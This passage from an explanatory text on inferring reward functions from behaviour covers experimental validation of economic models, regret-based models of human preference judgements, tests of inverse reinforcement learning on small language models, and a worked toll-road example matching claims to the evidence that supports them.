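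No family in the fitting data had ever been paid to send a child to school, so the researchers used differences in children's wages to estimate how families would respond to a grant. A child who goes to school gives up what they could have earned, and a grant for attending makes up for part of that loss.

For children aged 12 to 15 in the villages with grants, the predicted and observed attendance rates differed by less than a percentage point (74.9% and 74.4% for girls, 77.1% and 76.3% for boys). Changes in attendance are harder to match than levels, and the model's results on changes were mixed. It predicted that grants would raise attendance among girls in those villages by 10.1 points, and the measured rise was between 7.9 and 10.3 points, depending on the comparison. It predicted a similar rise for boys, but the measured effect was smaller and usually not distinguishable from zero.

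The model did worst for children who were behind in school and had just finished sixth grade. It overestimated attendance by 7.2 points for the girls and 8.4 for the boys. These children were deciding whether to start secondary school, where the grants were largest. However, there were too few of them to measure the programme's effect precisely.

Correctly predicting the outcome of an experiment is much better evidence than a good fit to the original data. Todd and Wolpin point out that researchers commonly revise a model until it fits the data they already have, which makes the fit less impressive. An analyst should write down the prediction before seeing the outcome. Where no experiment is possible, a sudden change in the rules can serve instead. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) fitted a model to retirement decisions at one firm and used it to forecast the effect of a one-off bonus for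 workers over 55 who left. Their model forecast the effect better than a purely statistical one.

The Mexican result supports the claim that the model predicts how families respond to money, but it doesn't identify a single reward. The value of money is almost constant in the estimates, so a grant adds a nearly known amount to the reward for attending school, and rewards that differ only by potential shaping all predict the same response to such a change. The result also doesn't show why families choose as they do. The model divides families into three hidden types and assigns two of them a lower value for schooling. Some of those families may value education as much as anyone but expect little from the local school.

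### Ask people, and model how they answer

Asking the commuter requires its own model, because answers are behaviour too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, treats statements and demonstrations alike as choices from a set of options. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen a stopped robot over one that carries on. Someone who tells it not to go into the water probably doesn't want it to stand still, or they would have said so. The analyst has to guess which options a demonstrator was choosing from, and may guess wrong, whereas a question can list them.

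Even then, the analyst can misread the answer. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues examined what people judge when they compare two short clips of behaviour. Researchers usually assumed that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Suppose a van is four steps from its destination and each step earns a reward of −1. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in the other it drives two steps further away. Both clips total −2, so under that assumption people should be indifferent.

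Knox and colleagues propose that people judge the decisions instead. They score each clip by its regret:

regret = V\*(start) − (total reward in the clip + V\*(end))

Here V\* is the value of acting as well as possible from that point on. Driving closer has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, while driving away has a regret of −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4. With softmax noise and σ = 1, about 98% of people should prefer the first clip.

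The researchers taught people a delivery game with known rewards, described in dollars, and asked them to compare pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They fitted the regret and total-reward models to the same answers and tested both on held-out answers. The regret model had a loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing, which means that they typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model predicted these people's answers better, but it left much about those answers unexplained.

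Using the wrong model of how respondents judge clips can have large effects. If people judge by total reward, adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change their answers about clips of equal length. But the reward for each step would then be +1 instead of −1, and a van that maximised its total reward would never arrive.

The most useful question to ask the commuter may be how long the toll road takes, because the analyst can check the answer. If the analyst asks whether the commuter minds paying tolls, there is no right answer to check against, and someone who has always avoided the toll road may say yes to make sense of their habit.

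### Try the method where the reward is known

One test is whether the method can recover a reward that is already known. If it can't, it shouldn't be trusted to infer an unknown one. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, ran this test on two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, then applied inverse reinforcement learning to the models' outputs to see whether they could recover that reward.

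The recovered rewards sorted 500 test sentences into toxic and non-toxic with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. But sorting sentences correctly is easier than recovering the reward. In a simpler test with single adjectives, the recovered reward identified most of the non-toxic sentences, but its ranking of all the sentences had a correlation of only 0.40 with the true ranking. Training also passed through many different rewards with similar accuracy, including some that gave large penalties for toxic sentences and others that gave large bonuses for harmless ones.

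The researchers' success with language models doesn't carry over to people, for three reasons. The models had been trained on one explicit reward, while a person may have several motives that nobody wrote down. The method also received pairs of outputs, a non-toxic one from the trained model and a toxic one from the model before that training, which indicated the difference to look for. No earlier version of the commuter, from before they came to dislike tolls, is available for comparison. Finally, a commuter can be wrong about where a road leads or how long it takes, while there is no similar uncertainty about what a sentence will contain after a language model adds a word to it.

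Cases where the method fails are more informative than cases where it works. When Joselowitz and colleagues started from a badly trained version of the smaller model, the accuracy of the recovered reward fell to 50%, no better than guessing. An analyst who plans to study people with false beliefs should at least try the method on simulated people with false beliefs. Games with points, such as the delivery game, let the analyst test the method on real people, though only within the game.

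### Why the commuter avoids the toll road

At least four explanations fit the commuter's 80%. To compare them, suppose that a minute of driving costs 0.1 and σ = 1.

- **Dislike of the toll.** The toll costs the commuter 2.39, which outweighs the ten minutes saved.
- **False belief.** The toll costs only 0.39, but the commuter thinks the toll road takes 40 minutes.
- **Habit.** The toll costs 0.39 and the commuter knows the times. On days when they think about it, they take the free road only 35% of the time. But on 69% of days they follow whichever route the satnav loads first, which is the free road.
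- **Unrecorded closures.** The commuter has the same reward and knowledge as in the case of habit, and always thinks about the choice. The toll road was shut on 69% of days, and the record doesn't mention it.

The analyst could waive the toll, show the commuter the real travel times, set the satnav to load the toll road first, or use the closure records to count only the days when both roads were open. The table gives the predicted share of days the commuter takes the free road.

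| Explanation | Waive the toll | Show the times | Switch the default | Count open days only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of the toll | 27% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False belief | 73% | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| Habit | 77% | 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Unrecorded closures | 77% | 80% | 80% | 35% |

Each test produces a large change under only one explanation. The exact figures depend on the assumed cost of a minute, so the analyst should look first at which test changes the share, and then at how much. After 100 days with no toll, the margin of error would be about eight or nine percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish 27% from 73% but not 73% from 77%.

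The order of the tests matters because one test can affect the results of another. News that the toll has gone might prompt a habitual commuter to think about the route every day. They would then take the free road 27% of the time, exactly as someone who dislikes the toll would. A sign showing the travel times could also prompt them to think and bring the share to 35%, which would look like a corrected false belief. So the analyst should start with the closure records, since the commuter never notices that test, and switch the default before putting up signs or waiving the toll. A sign that asks "Which way today?" without giving the times would help to separate habit from ignorance. The satnav test would miss some habits, since a driver might turn left at the junction whatever the screen shows.

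We can check whether some explanations are plausible before running any experiment. Closures alone could hide a preference for the toll road only if it was shut on more than 60% of days, and the commuter would surely mention that if asked. If it was shut on 20% of days, the free road's share on open days is 75%, and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.10 but still favors the free road.

More than one explanation can be true. A commuter might somewhat dislike the toll and also overestimate the time, so two of the tests would each move the share part of the way. The analyst should then fit both causes together and report a range for each.

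### Wording for each level of evidence

Suppose the commuter's share falls to 27% when the toll goes and none of the other tests moves it. The analyst can make stronger statements as the evidence builds up:

| Evidence so far | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The reward fits the record | "This commuter took the free road on 80% of recorded days." |
| Every reward that fits agrees, under a stated planner | "If this commuter knows both travel times and chooses by the softmax rule, the toll matters more to them than ten minutes of driving." |
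| The analyst correctly predicted the effect of waiving the toll | "This commuter would use the toll road much more if it were free." |
| The tests for false belief, habit and closures found nothing, and the commuter's own account agrees | "This commuter probably avoids the toll road because they dislike paying the toll." |
| The commuter has seen the yearly cost in time and money, thought about it and still chooses the free road | "This commuter prefers to spend the extra ten minutes rather than pay." |

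A method's success in a test with a known reward doesn't justify a stronger claim about the commuter. That success belongs in the description of the method, along with the kind of demonstrator, for example, "This method recovered rewards that identified toxic sentences from the outputs of two small language models."
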